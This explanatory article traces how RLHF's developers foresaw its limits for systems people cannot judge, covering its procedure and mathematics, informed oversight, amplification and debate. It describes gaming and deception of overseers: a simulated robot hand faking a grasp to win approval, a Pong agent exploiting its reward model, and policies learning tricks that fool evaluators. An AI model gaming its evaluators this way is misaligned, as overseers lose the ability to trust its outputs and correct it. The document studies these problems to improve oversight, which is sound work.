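# Why the originators of RLHF expected it to fail for superhuman systems

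## Training from human ratings, and who developed it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's judgments of its outputs. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error so that it earns more of a numerical reward. In a board game, the reward is easy to define because the rules determine who won. But nobody knows how to write a formula for how well a system summarises an article or how helpfully it answers a question. In RLHF, people compare outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it the principal paradigm for fine-tuning AI models.

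Several of the people who developed RLHF also said that it would not be enough for systems whose work people cannot judge, some of them years before it reached a commercial chatbot. The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. A year later, three of its six authors helped write *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, which warns that any solution that fails to scale along with the systems it trains "can only serve as a stopgap". Their reason for expecting RLHF to fall short lies in one step of the procedure, so this section describes the procedure first.

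### The procedure

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give perhaps the clearest description in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They wanted a language model to summarise Reddit posts, and started with one that already wrote passable summaries because they had trained it to imitate human-written ones. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Given an input, it assigns a probability to each possible output. The rest of the training has four steps.

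1. The policy (or several versions of it) writes different outputs for the same input.
2. A person, the evaluator, reads two of them and picks the better one.
3. Researchers fit a reward model, a network that takes in an output and returns a single number, so that its numbers predict the evaluators' picks.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher on the reward model.

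The researchers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's outputs and repeat the process. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic did this about once a week for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Evaluators compare outputs instead of scoring them because Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to be consistent about which of two things is better than about how good each one is. A single ranking also provides many comparisons. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that directly preceded ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

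Write r(A) for the number that the reward model gives to output A. The link between these numbers and people's choices is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that an evaluator picks A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction. This is called the Bradley–Terry model. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula to calculate the expected result from the gap between two players' ratings, and a one-point difference in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

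To fit the reward model, researchers minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. A comparison adds about 0.13 to the total when the chosen output scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Fitting therefore moves the scores towards people's rankings of the outputs.

The last step has a safeguard. The policy does not maximise r alone but

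R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here x is the input, y the output, π the policy in training, π₀ the model it started from, and β the strength of the penalty. An output that the policy produces ten times as often as the starting model did receives a penalty of 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) explain that the penalty preserves some variety in the outputs and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are still meaningful.

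A reward model becomes less reliable once a policy has trained against it for long enough. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted one reward model to each half, trained a policy against one of them and used the other as an independent check. The two reward models roughly agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one the policy was training against scored it higher than the other did, so part of the apparent improvement was not real.

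Developers now use RLHF alongside other methods. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised September 2026) describes it as one part of "post-training", which is all the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. The model first learns to imitate good answers. RLHF and related methods then shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and a newer technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains the model on problems such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Those problems don't require an evaluator, so the doubts about RLHF apply most to work that can't be checked automatically.

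### What the evaluator has to be able to do

People may write examples for the policy to imitate beforehand, but once reinforcement learning starts, human judgment enters only through the comparisons in step 2. The reward model learns to predict the evaluators' choices, and the policy learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point but adds no information about which outputs are good. The method therefore assumes that evaluators can tell the better output from the worse one.

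Training from human ratings requires the evaluator to judge the result but not to be able to do the task, which is much of the method's appeal. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where people "can only recognize the desired behavior" and could not demonstrate it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. But a task can be easier to judge than to perform and still be too hard to judge.

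The 2017 method allowed for evaluators' mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The chance of picking A is then 0.9σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05, which is still above one half whenever A has the higher score, so enough comparisons will recover the right order. Mistakes that consistently favor the same kind of answer do more damage. If most evaluators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model that predicts them perfectly will score the wrong answer higher, and the policy will learn to give confident wrong answers. More comparisons from the same people will only make that result more certain.

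Evaluators make this mistake even on easy material. The crowdworkers whom Bai and colleagues hired often preferred answers containing broken web links, although they had been told that lying is not helpful and could have checked the links by clicking on them. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Their evaluators liked the results very much, possibly because some of them treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues therefore claimed only that their training fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

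Dead links reflect a lack of care, though, which more time or better pay might fix. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) class such lapses as tractable. But people can also judge badly even with full information and plenty of time. The paper classes this problem as fundamental and predicts that it will be especially serious for superhuman models. This problem also worried the method's developers.

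### Superhuman at a task

A superhuman system is ordinarily one that outperforms people, but for RLHF the important threshold is whether the system's outputs on a task are beyond what people can reliably judge unaided. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper on supervising models stronger than their supervisors, describes future superhuman models in these terms, as behaving in ways too complex for people to evaluate reliably.

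A system can outperform people at a task while they can still easily judge its work. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the first paper, reports "sometimes superhuman" play in environments such as Atari games by agents that learned from human comparisons. People could still tell from a short clip which player was doing better. Leike and colleagues give an example from computer science, where finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take a computer exponentially long, but checking a proposed trip is quick. But they note that judging a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as working it out, because there is little to inspect, unless the system must also explain its answer.

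RLHF's developers list work that people would struggle to evaluate directly, such as machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein, the internal activations of a neural network, or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects come late. A machine could do any of this work without being better than people at everything. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for superhuman ability across virtually all tasks, and notes that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not general enough to count. So if the developers were right, RLHF would not have to fail all at once. It would fail on some tasks while still working well on others, perhaps within the same model.

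### The originators

Six people wrote the 2017 paper, which worked with simulated robots and video games: Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Tom Brown. At OpenAI, Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon and Geoffrey Irving then joined Christiano, Amodei and Brown on the 2019 paper, which applied the method to the language model GPT-2. Christiano led the 2020 work on summaries, with a team that included Stiennon, Long Ouyang and Ryan Lowe. Leike, who had moved to OpenAI, led the InstructGPT project with Lowe. Ouyang was its first author, and John Schulman was a co-author. Yuntao Bai was first author of Anthropic's 2022 paper, and his co-authors included Amodei and Brown, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic.

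These originators never stated their expectations as a group. A sentence in a paper with twenty authors is weak evidence of what any one of them believed, much weaker than a post that person wrote alone.

Christiano and colleagues did not invent learning from preferences either, as they acknowledged, but they scaled it up. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern approach to two independent papers from 2011. In a slightly earlier method, called TAMER, people rated an agent's actions directly. The name RLHF came later. This older work was not about superhuman systems. In *APRIL*, for instance, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had in mind swarms of robots, for which an expert can neither write down a reward nor demonstrate the right behaviour but can still rank what the robots do. They tested their algorithm on a simulated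 car that has to climb a hill and on a simulated cancer treatment, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough.

### Conditions, doubts and forecasts

The originators' statements about the limits of RLHF vary considerably in strength, and "they expected it to fail" describes some much more accurately than others.

The mildest kind of statement is conditional. In the 2017 blog post, OpenAI wrote that the method can do no better than the evaluator's "intuition about what behaviors look correct". OpenAI did not predict in that sentence when, or whether, human judgment would fail. The sentence becomes a forecast only if we also assume that AI systems will do things people cannot judge and that nothing will improve people's ability to judge them.

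*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* goes further, concluding from its experiments that techniques like RLHF "may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work". This doubt is explicitly about superhuman models, but it is hedged: "may" and "without further work" leave open the possibility that an improved form of the method could work.

Leike and colleagues come close to forecasting failure outright when they write that tasks people find hard to evaluate directly "cannot be solved with reward modeling by unaided humans". The claim is unhedged but narrow, since it covers one class of tasks, sets no date, and applies only to people working without help. In the same paper, they propose giving evaluators AI assistants that have themselves learned from human feedback, and they regard the result as reward modelling applied again, not as a replacement for it. Casper and colleagues, by contrast,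 define RLHF so that a method that overcame one of its fundamental limitations would no longer be a form of RLHF. Two researchers could therefore agree about what will happen to human evaluators and still disagree about whether RLHF has failed, because only one of them counts the assisted version as RLHF.

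## 2014 to 2017: the limit was stated before and with the first results

Christiano wrote about the limits of human approval three years before the 2017 paper. In a 2014 essay, which the website Arbital carries as *Approval directed agents*, he imagined a person, Hugh, and a machine, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano offered this as an alternative to giving machines goals of their own, because a machine with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users and hide it. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would just do careless work, and people would soon notice.

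The drawback is that the quality of Arthur's decisions is, as Christiano wrote, "limited by the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". In a game of chess, Arthur will play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when they aren't.

Christiano mostly treated this as a ceiling on usefulness. If Arthur turned out smarter than Hugh expected, some of his intelligence would go to waste, and people could fix that by trial and error. But elsewhere in the essay he described a worse problem, which is that Hugh might rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and a machine that maximises his ratings might find and take that action. The two problems would affect a brilliant chess machine trained on Hugh's approval differently. It will play about as well as Hugh can judge if approval only sets a ceiling, but if it also exploits his mistakes, it will lose games by playing bad moves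 that impress him.

Christiano thought Hugh's judgment could improve. Hugh could spend hours on a rating, use computers and assistants, or rate how a chess program searches through positions rather than its final move. Arthur could also advise him, so that the overseer and the machine became more capable together. Christiano said he was "cautiously optimistic" that the overseer would not need to be extremely powerful.

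He was less comfortable with the version closest to RLHF, in which the machine learns what Hugh approves of from labelled examples. He called it promising but wouldn't have wanted to use it in a high-stakes situation. He later added a note that systems trained almost entirely by example now seemed to him a workable target.

### Why a smarter overseer can still be fooled

In 2016 Christiano turned to the narrower question of how an overseer should set an agent's rewards so that the agent's best strategy is to behave well. He called this the reward engineering problem, a name he took from the researcher Daniel Dewey. He assumed that the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 for everything it does in an episode, and that training will make it very good at earning reward. He also assumed that the overseer is smarter than the agent, makes good decisions, and can spend as long as necessary on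 each evaluation.

Christiano considered three approaches. In the first, the overseer demonstrates the task for the agent to imitate. In the second, researchers infer a reward function from the overseer's behaviour. In the third, which he called direct supervision, the overseer rates what the agent did or compares two attempts. RLHF is the version of direct supervision that uses comparisons.

In his example of how direct supervision fails, someone asks the agent for an original drawing, and the agent copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent only has to look at one picture to make the copy, but the overseer might have to consider every existing picture to detect it. Even an overseer much more intelligent than the agent can give the copy full marks, because the agent has information the overseer lacks about where the drawing came from.

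Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* puts it in terms of estimates, and a little algebra shows why information matters so much. Let U(y) be the true value of an output y, and let the overseer's rating be

B(y) = U(y) + e(y),

where e(y) is the overseer's error. An agent that maximises its expected rating maximises the expected value of U plus the expected value of e. If the agent cannot predict the error, so that it expects the same error whatever it does, e makes no difference to its choice and it will pick the output that it expects to be best. But an agent that knows it has copied a picture can predict that the overseer will overrate the result. Training then rewards the agent for making e large as well as for making U large.

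So the overseer has to understand how the agent produced the output as well as examine it. Christiano's main proposal was to show the overseer the agent's computation. This makes copying easy to detect if the agent was visibly looking at a particular painting while it drew, but detection is much harder if the agent had memorised the painting in its network. Researchers could also train the agent to explain its outputs, but an honest explanation will sometimes lower the rating, for example by revealing that a drawing was copied, so the agent would have a reason to leave out what the overseer needs to know.

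The other two approaches don't avoid the problem. For instance, researchers might train an imitator by rewarding the agent when a second network cannot tell the agent's drawings from the overseer's. That network will have the same trouble recognising a copy as the overseer did.

Plagiarised art is a low-stakes example, and at least one reader asked why anyone should worry about it. A later version of the argument used an agent that defends a computer system against attackers, where a defence that only looks sound could do serious damage. Taylor et al. (2016), a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, also listed among its open problems how to train systems whose actions an overseer can meaningfully assess.

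Christiano thought it unlikely that people would manage to train robustly beneficial reinforcement learning agents if nobody could solve the reward engineering problem in practice, but he was optimistic about progress. He had assumed that the overseer had every advantage in intelligence and time, and direct supervision could still fail. This matters for superhuman systems because people who rate a system that is better than they are at the task don't have the advantage in intelligence.

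### Scalable oversight, when judgment was only expensive

In the same year, Christiano and Schulman co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which gave a related problem its usual name, "scalable oversight". The problem is how to get good behaviour from a system when people can properly inspect only a small amount of its work. The paper uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. The best measure of its work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to get, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, and these don't quite match what the user cares about.

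Amodei explained it more simply that August in an interview with Conn (2016), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*. If a robot asked everyone in the building whether each object it found on the floor was theirs, it would always do the right thing, but nobody would buy it because it would ask questions every two minutes. Ideally, the robot would ask a couple of times and then work out which things people want to keep.

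In both examples, someone can give the right answer, but getting it takes too much time to do often. The user knows whether the phone on the floor is theirs, and a few hours' inspection would show whether the office is clean. In Christiano's picture example, the overseer can inspect the drawing for hours and still be wrong. More money, or a system that learns more from each answer, would solve the robot's problem but would not help the overseer judge the drawing correctly.

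The remedies in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suit cases where evaluating every episode would take too much time or money. The main one is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward for only a small fraction of episodes. One way to do this is to train a model that predicts the missing rewards, which is close to what RLHF does. Amodei and colleagues also suggested that rare but reliable inspections would discourage a robot from hiding a mess under the rug, though this only works if the inspector looks there.

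"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses faulty measures as a cause of reward hacking. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might close its eyes. A robot rewarded for using bleach, because heavy use usually goes with a clean office, might pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach example illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. In both examples, the fault lies in a formula or a sensor, not in a person's considered judgment. Amodei and colleagues also avoided resting their case on superintelligence, because they thought it led to needlessly speculative discussion. The paper is therefore poor evidence that they expected human feedback to fail for superhuman systems in particular.

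The 2016 use of "scalable oversight" is easy to misread now because the term has changed meaning. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the challenge of overseeing AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), covers both meanings, citing the high cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. The older problem, the cost of frequent evaluation, remains. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both the 2016 and 2022 definitions, and reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

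### The core argument, with numbers

Christiano's essays and the discussion of Goodhart's law together supply most of a four-step argument that RLHF should fail on work people cannot judge.

1. Training rewards outputs that look good to the evaluator.
2. Where the evaluator cannot check an output, looking good and being good can come apart.
3. The more strongly training optimises the policy, the more reliably it will find outputs that look better than they are.
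4. If evaluators make the same mistake systematically, collecting more of their judgments will not correct it.

The preference formula makes this concrete. Suppose that a question has one correct answer and one wrong answer, and that a share p of evaluators prefer the correct one. Let d be the reward model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one. With many comparisons, the average loss is

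−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d),

which is smallest when σ(d) = p, or equivalently when

d = ln [p / (1 − p)].

If 90% of evaluators prefer the correct answer, d is ln 9, or about 2.2, and training will favour the correct answer. If the evaluators split evenly, d is zero. If only 30% prefer the correct answer, d is about −0.85, and training will favour the wrong one.

The number of comparisons does not appear in the formula for d and only affects how closely the reward model approaches d. In the 30% case, having fewer labels is a slight advantage because a majority of evaluators is more likely to prefer the correct answer by chance. The probability of this is about 16% with five evaluators and below one in ten thousand with 101.

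The policy then magnifies whatever the reward model has learned. When training maximises the penalised reward R, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the correct answer by e^(d/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. Suppose that the starting model gives each answer half the time:

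| Evaluators who prefer the correct answer | Learned gap d | Correct answers after training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | −0.85 | 30% | 15.5% | 0.02% |

At β = 1, the policy gives the correct answer exactly as often as evaluators prefer it. With stronger optimisation, if 70% of evaluators prefer the wrong answer, the policy almost never gives the correct one. Stronger optimisation causes both RLHF's success in the top row and its failure in the bottom row.

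An output can also be very rare before training and become common after it. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting model's outputs contains a trick that fools evaluators, and the reward model scores these outputs three points higher than the honest ones. At β = 1, the trained policy will use the trick about 2% of the time, which researchers could easily overlook. At β = 0.3, it will use the trick about 96% of the time. A method can therefore look fine in early tests and fail later with the same evaluators and reward model, just because the optimisation became stronger.

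The second step is the most disputable because whether it holds depends on the task. People can check many things they couldn't have produced, and the argument doesn't apply to those. It also doesn't show that what looks good will differ much from what is good. In the middle row of the table, evaluators learn nothing useful but also do no harm.

The fourth step also has an exception, because researchers who know how their evaluators go wrong may be able to allow for it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what a system does and choose according to what they believe happened. It proves that, under certain conditions, ordinary RLHF is guaranteed to produce a policy that makes its performance look better than it is, goes out of its way to make a good impression, or does both. The paper then assumes that researchers know what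 the evaluators can and cannot see and account for it. In some cases, the evaluators' comparisons are then enough to recover what people want, up to a constant that doesn't affect the policy. In other realistic cases, several incompatible answers fit the comparisons equally well, and more feedback cannot show which is right.

### Robots and Atari games

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) was mainly an attempt to reduce the amount of human feedback that training required. Reinforcement learning needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to rate in full. The paper aimed to cut the feedback by several orders of magnitude by using a reward model to score behaviour that no human had seen.

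They tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The agent never saw the real reward, and in the games they covered the part of the screen that shows the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the one in which better things happened, or answered "tie" or "can't tell". A typical choice took three to five seconds, and a whole experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. As baselines, the researchers trained some agents on the real reward and others on comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with more real reward.

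With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as those trained on the real reward. In one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, human feedback clearly beat the program's perfect feedback, apparently because the contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright.

The games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents improved substantially at most of them but often fell short of agents trained on the real score. But in the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the real score with the standard algorithm. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely earns a point, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

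Christiano and colleagues also taught agents behaviors for which no reward function existed, the best known being a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. The training took about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. They also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. It worked, but OpenAI called the resulting backflip "a lot less elegant".

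For these tasks, the method had largely solved the problem of cost. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' experience. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage cost about $36 and the computing for an Atari run cost about $25, so reducing feedback further would have brought little benefit.

One result already pointed to the other problem, evaluators who cannot judge. In the game Qbert, agents that learned from the program's perfect comparisons eventually did about as well as agents trained on the real score, but agents that learned from human comparisons never got past the first level. The researchers suggested that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and hard to evaluate, even though the contractors had instructions to play each game for five minutes before they started. The evidence is thin, since the human-feedback result comes from a single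 run and the contractors may also have been inconsistent. But the agents, the game and the learning method were the same in both cases, and the main difference was who chose between the clips.

The Qbert agents failed harmlessly, because they only played badly and anyone could see it from the score. When a contractor answered "can't tell", the researchers left that comparison out. This kept guesses out of the reward model's training data, but it only works when evaluators realise they can't tell.

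### The hand in front of the camera

The OpenAI blog post about the paper describes another experiment, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding it. The evaluators saw a flat picture with few clues to depth, so they didn't realise the robot wasn't holding the object, and they approved.

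Trial and error produced a movement that earned approval, and training reinforced it, without the robot needing to know that it was deceiving anyone. Even if evaluators only thought the fake grasp looked as good as a real one, the learned gap between them was zero, as in the middle row of the table, so the reward did not favour the real grasp. The robot was likely to find the fake grasp first, because a real one requires precise contact with the object and moving a hand in front of a camera does not.

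The researchers saw a different kind of failure in the game Pong. When they collected all the human feedback at the beginning of training and then stopped, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, so it hit the ball back and forth endlessly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's post about the same work, explains why. As the agent kept exploring, it reached situations on which the reward model had no feedback, and the model overestimated the reward there. Any evaluator shown those endless rallies could have seen that the agent wasn't winning, so continued feedback was a good remedy. For the robot hand, more feedback of the same kind would have made things worse, because evaluators would have kept approving of the fake grasp.

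The researchers fixed the problem with the robot hand by adding thick white lines to the scene. The lines made depth easy to judge, so evaluators could tell whether the robot was really holding the object. They don't mention any change to the learning algorithm in the post.

The researchers could add the white lines because they could tell that the robot wasn't grasping the object, and they understood why it seemed to be from the camera's angle. They knew which simple piece of information the evaluators were missing and how to supply it. With a superhuman system, there may be nobody in the researchers' position. If a system writes a proof of security with a flaw too subtle for any expert to find, no one will know that the evaluators need help, let alone what information would help them.

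The fix still gives some reason for optimism. Once the evaluators had better information, the same kind of training worked. This is roughly what Christiano had hoped for in 2014 when he gave Hugh computers and assistants. It was unclear whether people could keep improving what evaluators saw as fast as systems found new ways to look good, preferably before anyone had noticed the trick.

In OpenAI's post, Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray warn that the algorithm's performance is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition", and that in some domains agents may learn to trick their evaluators. A robot that was much worse than a person at picking things up had already tricked its evaluators. The paper itself includes neither the warning nor the robot example. Christiano later wrote that he had worked on RLHF partly to encourage research on fixes for its limits.

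The DeepMind post, published a day earlier, is more reassuring. It describes the reward hacking in Pong but says that repeated feedback lets a human "spot and correct any undesired behaviours", which it calls a crucial part of any safety system. This was true of the endless rallies in Pong, but the evaluators of the robot hand did not spot the undesired behaviour until someone changed what they could see.

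The Register quoted the warning as early as June 2017, in *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*. But the article, including Amodei's comments, is mostly about how expensive human feedback is for complicated tasks. Amodei suggested that people could give more information in less time by using language or pointing at parts of the screen, and said that the results were so far limited to very simple environments.

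In a July 2017 interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei said an AI that destroyed humanity was possible in principle but rejected the view that this was the default outcome. OpenAI's safety team then consisted of him and Christiano. He thought there might be a better than even chance that it would become clear how to make artificial general intelligence safe as it came closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is worth having even if the smoke turns out to come from a barbecue.

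## 2017 to 2019: a first step toward methods for tasks people cannot judge

Within eighteen months of the 2017 paper that made RLHF practical, several of its authors had published proposals for training AI systems on work that people cannot judge alone. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote two of them at OpenAI, iterated amplification and debate. Leike, Martic and Legg wrote the third, recursive reward modelling, with colleagues at DeepMind. All three proposals keep a human evaluator and give that person help from AI.

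### Why Christiano built RLHF first

Christiano gave his reasons in January 2023, when some safety researchers were arguing that RLHF had done more harm than good by making AI more profitable. He wrote that since 2015 he had thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, rate a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train the system towards the highly rated ones. He expected simple versions of this to run into difficulties and "potentially to be totally unworkable", partly because consequences are hard to evaluate. A system might also behave well until it could cause trouble too quickly for anyone to correct, and evaluators would struggle to judge during training how likely that was.

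He was much less sure about the timing. He called it "very unclear" whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI was powerful enough to completely transform society, including alignment research. If they became fatal only afterwards, people would have far better tools for dealing with them. He therefore had doubts about RLHF but did not firmly predict that it would fail.

He wrote that he worked on RLHF "to try to facilitate and motivate work on fixes". Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical for mundane reasons, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. It is hard to persuade people to fix a method's subtle failures before anyone has built it and seen it fail. The more ambitious methods he had in mind also learned from expensive human judgment, so researchers had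 to get that part working first.

After the RLHF work on robots and Atari games, Christiano planned to have a version for language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Both took about two and a half times as long as planned. Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, also wanted to start with RLHF and then use debate to go beyond it.

Christiano wrote all this more than five years after the 2017 paper, while defending his work against critics, but he already had these doubts before the paper. His essays of 2014 and 2016 describe overseers who cannot judge what they see. In a 2018 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he imagined an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with an inscrutable argument from physics. People could either approve the design and see what happens, or refuse everything they don't understand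 and permanently give up much of what the AI could do.

The documents support Christiano's account of his motives less directly. The 2017 paper justifies its method mainly as a way to save human time. The best evidence that he saw RLHF as a component of something larger is that he used it as one less than a year later. The debate proposal included a model of human judgments like the one in the 2017 paper, also to save human time.

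### Iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei were interested in tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these tasks or take in enough information to judge how well an AI does them. People may be able to judge the results after several years, but a system that waits years for each piece of feedback will learn very slowly.

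Their main example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. People's judgments of the designs may be far from the best possible, and collecting data on how such systems turn out would take ten years. But a person can break the question into parts, such as which design would be more useful, which would cost more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost can then be split into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and each of these can be split further.

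Amplification trains an AI system to answer questions by repeating the following steps.

1. A person receives a question and thinks of sub-questions that would help to answer it.
2. Copies of the current system answer the sub-questions, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
3. A second model learns to imitate how the person chooses sub-questions and combines answers, so that most of the training can run without them.
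4. The system learns to give, in one go, the answers that this team produces.

At first the system answers at random, so it can only learn to answer questions that the person can answer alone. Once it has learned those, the person can use its answers to work out slightly harder questions, which the system then learns to answer too. The person and the system together are always a little better than the system alone, and the system keeps learning to match them.

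If all goes well, the final system approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the person could do. If everyone on the team asked five sub-questions, the tenth level would have nearly ten million questions. Nobody has to assemble the team, because each round of training adds only one level.

The evaluator in RLHF has to judge whether a finished answer is good, while in amplification they only have to decide which smaller questions matter and what to conclude from the answers. Those decisions also depend on the evaluator's values, for instance how they weigh a cheaper transit system against a more reliable one.

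Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five puzzles. In one of them, each of 64 points has an arrow leading to a point, and the system has to work out where following the arrows for a given number of steps leads. A 40-step question can be split into finding where 20 steps lead and then where another 20 steps lead from there. The system learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. It required between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to break up a question, whereas ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers.

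A hand-written program, not a person, produced these examples. The results therefore show that a system can learn reliably from its own team's answers, but, as the researchers acknowledged, the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They thought people probably could, since human organisations often outperform individuals despite their members' conflicting interests. Copies of an AI trained only to answer the question need not have such conflicts. The teamwork also doesn't have to be efficient, because the system can still learn if ten copies together do just 10% better than one.

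The puzzles also had unusually few sources of error, because the program always broke up questions correctly and always received correct answers to the most basic ones. Suppose instead that every answer depends on two answers from the level below and is wrong if either of them is wrong. If 1% of the answers at the bottom are wrong, independently of each other, and nobody catches any mistakes, 47% of the answers six levels up will be wrong. Amplification of this kind therefore needs people who notice when the answers they receive are inconsistent.

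### Debate

Amplification depends on a person thinking of the right sub-questions, and people often don't know what they are missing. The evaluators of the simulated robot hand didn't know to ask how far the hand was from the object. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI system look for the weak point in the first system's answer.

In their proposal, two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and that system wins. The systems learn by playing against copies of themselves, as AlphaZero learned Go and chess. After training, they can answer questions without a debate.

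For example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then says the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of the passport, but Alice had a reason to mention it because it could help her win.

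The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly. The debate can also be short, because the systems follow a single line of argument rather than going through every argument about Alaska and Bali. A system that abandons its answer halfway through loses.

#### What a limited judge could settle in theory

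Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to explain why a debate might help. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time doesn't grow too fast as the question gets longer.

| How the judge reaches an answer to question q | Formula | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Works it out alone | H(q) | P |
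| Checks a solution x that an AI proposes | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Hears a proposal x and an opponent's reply y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Hears a debate with many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

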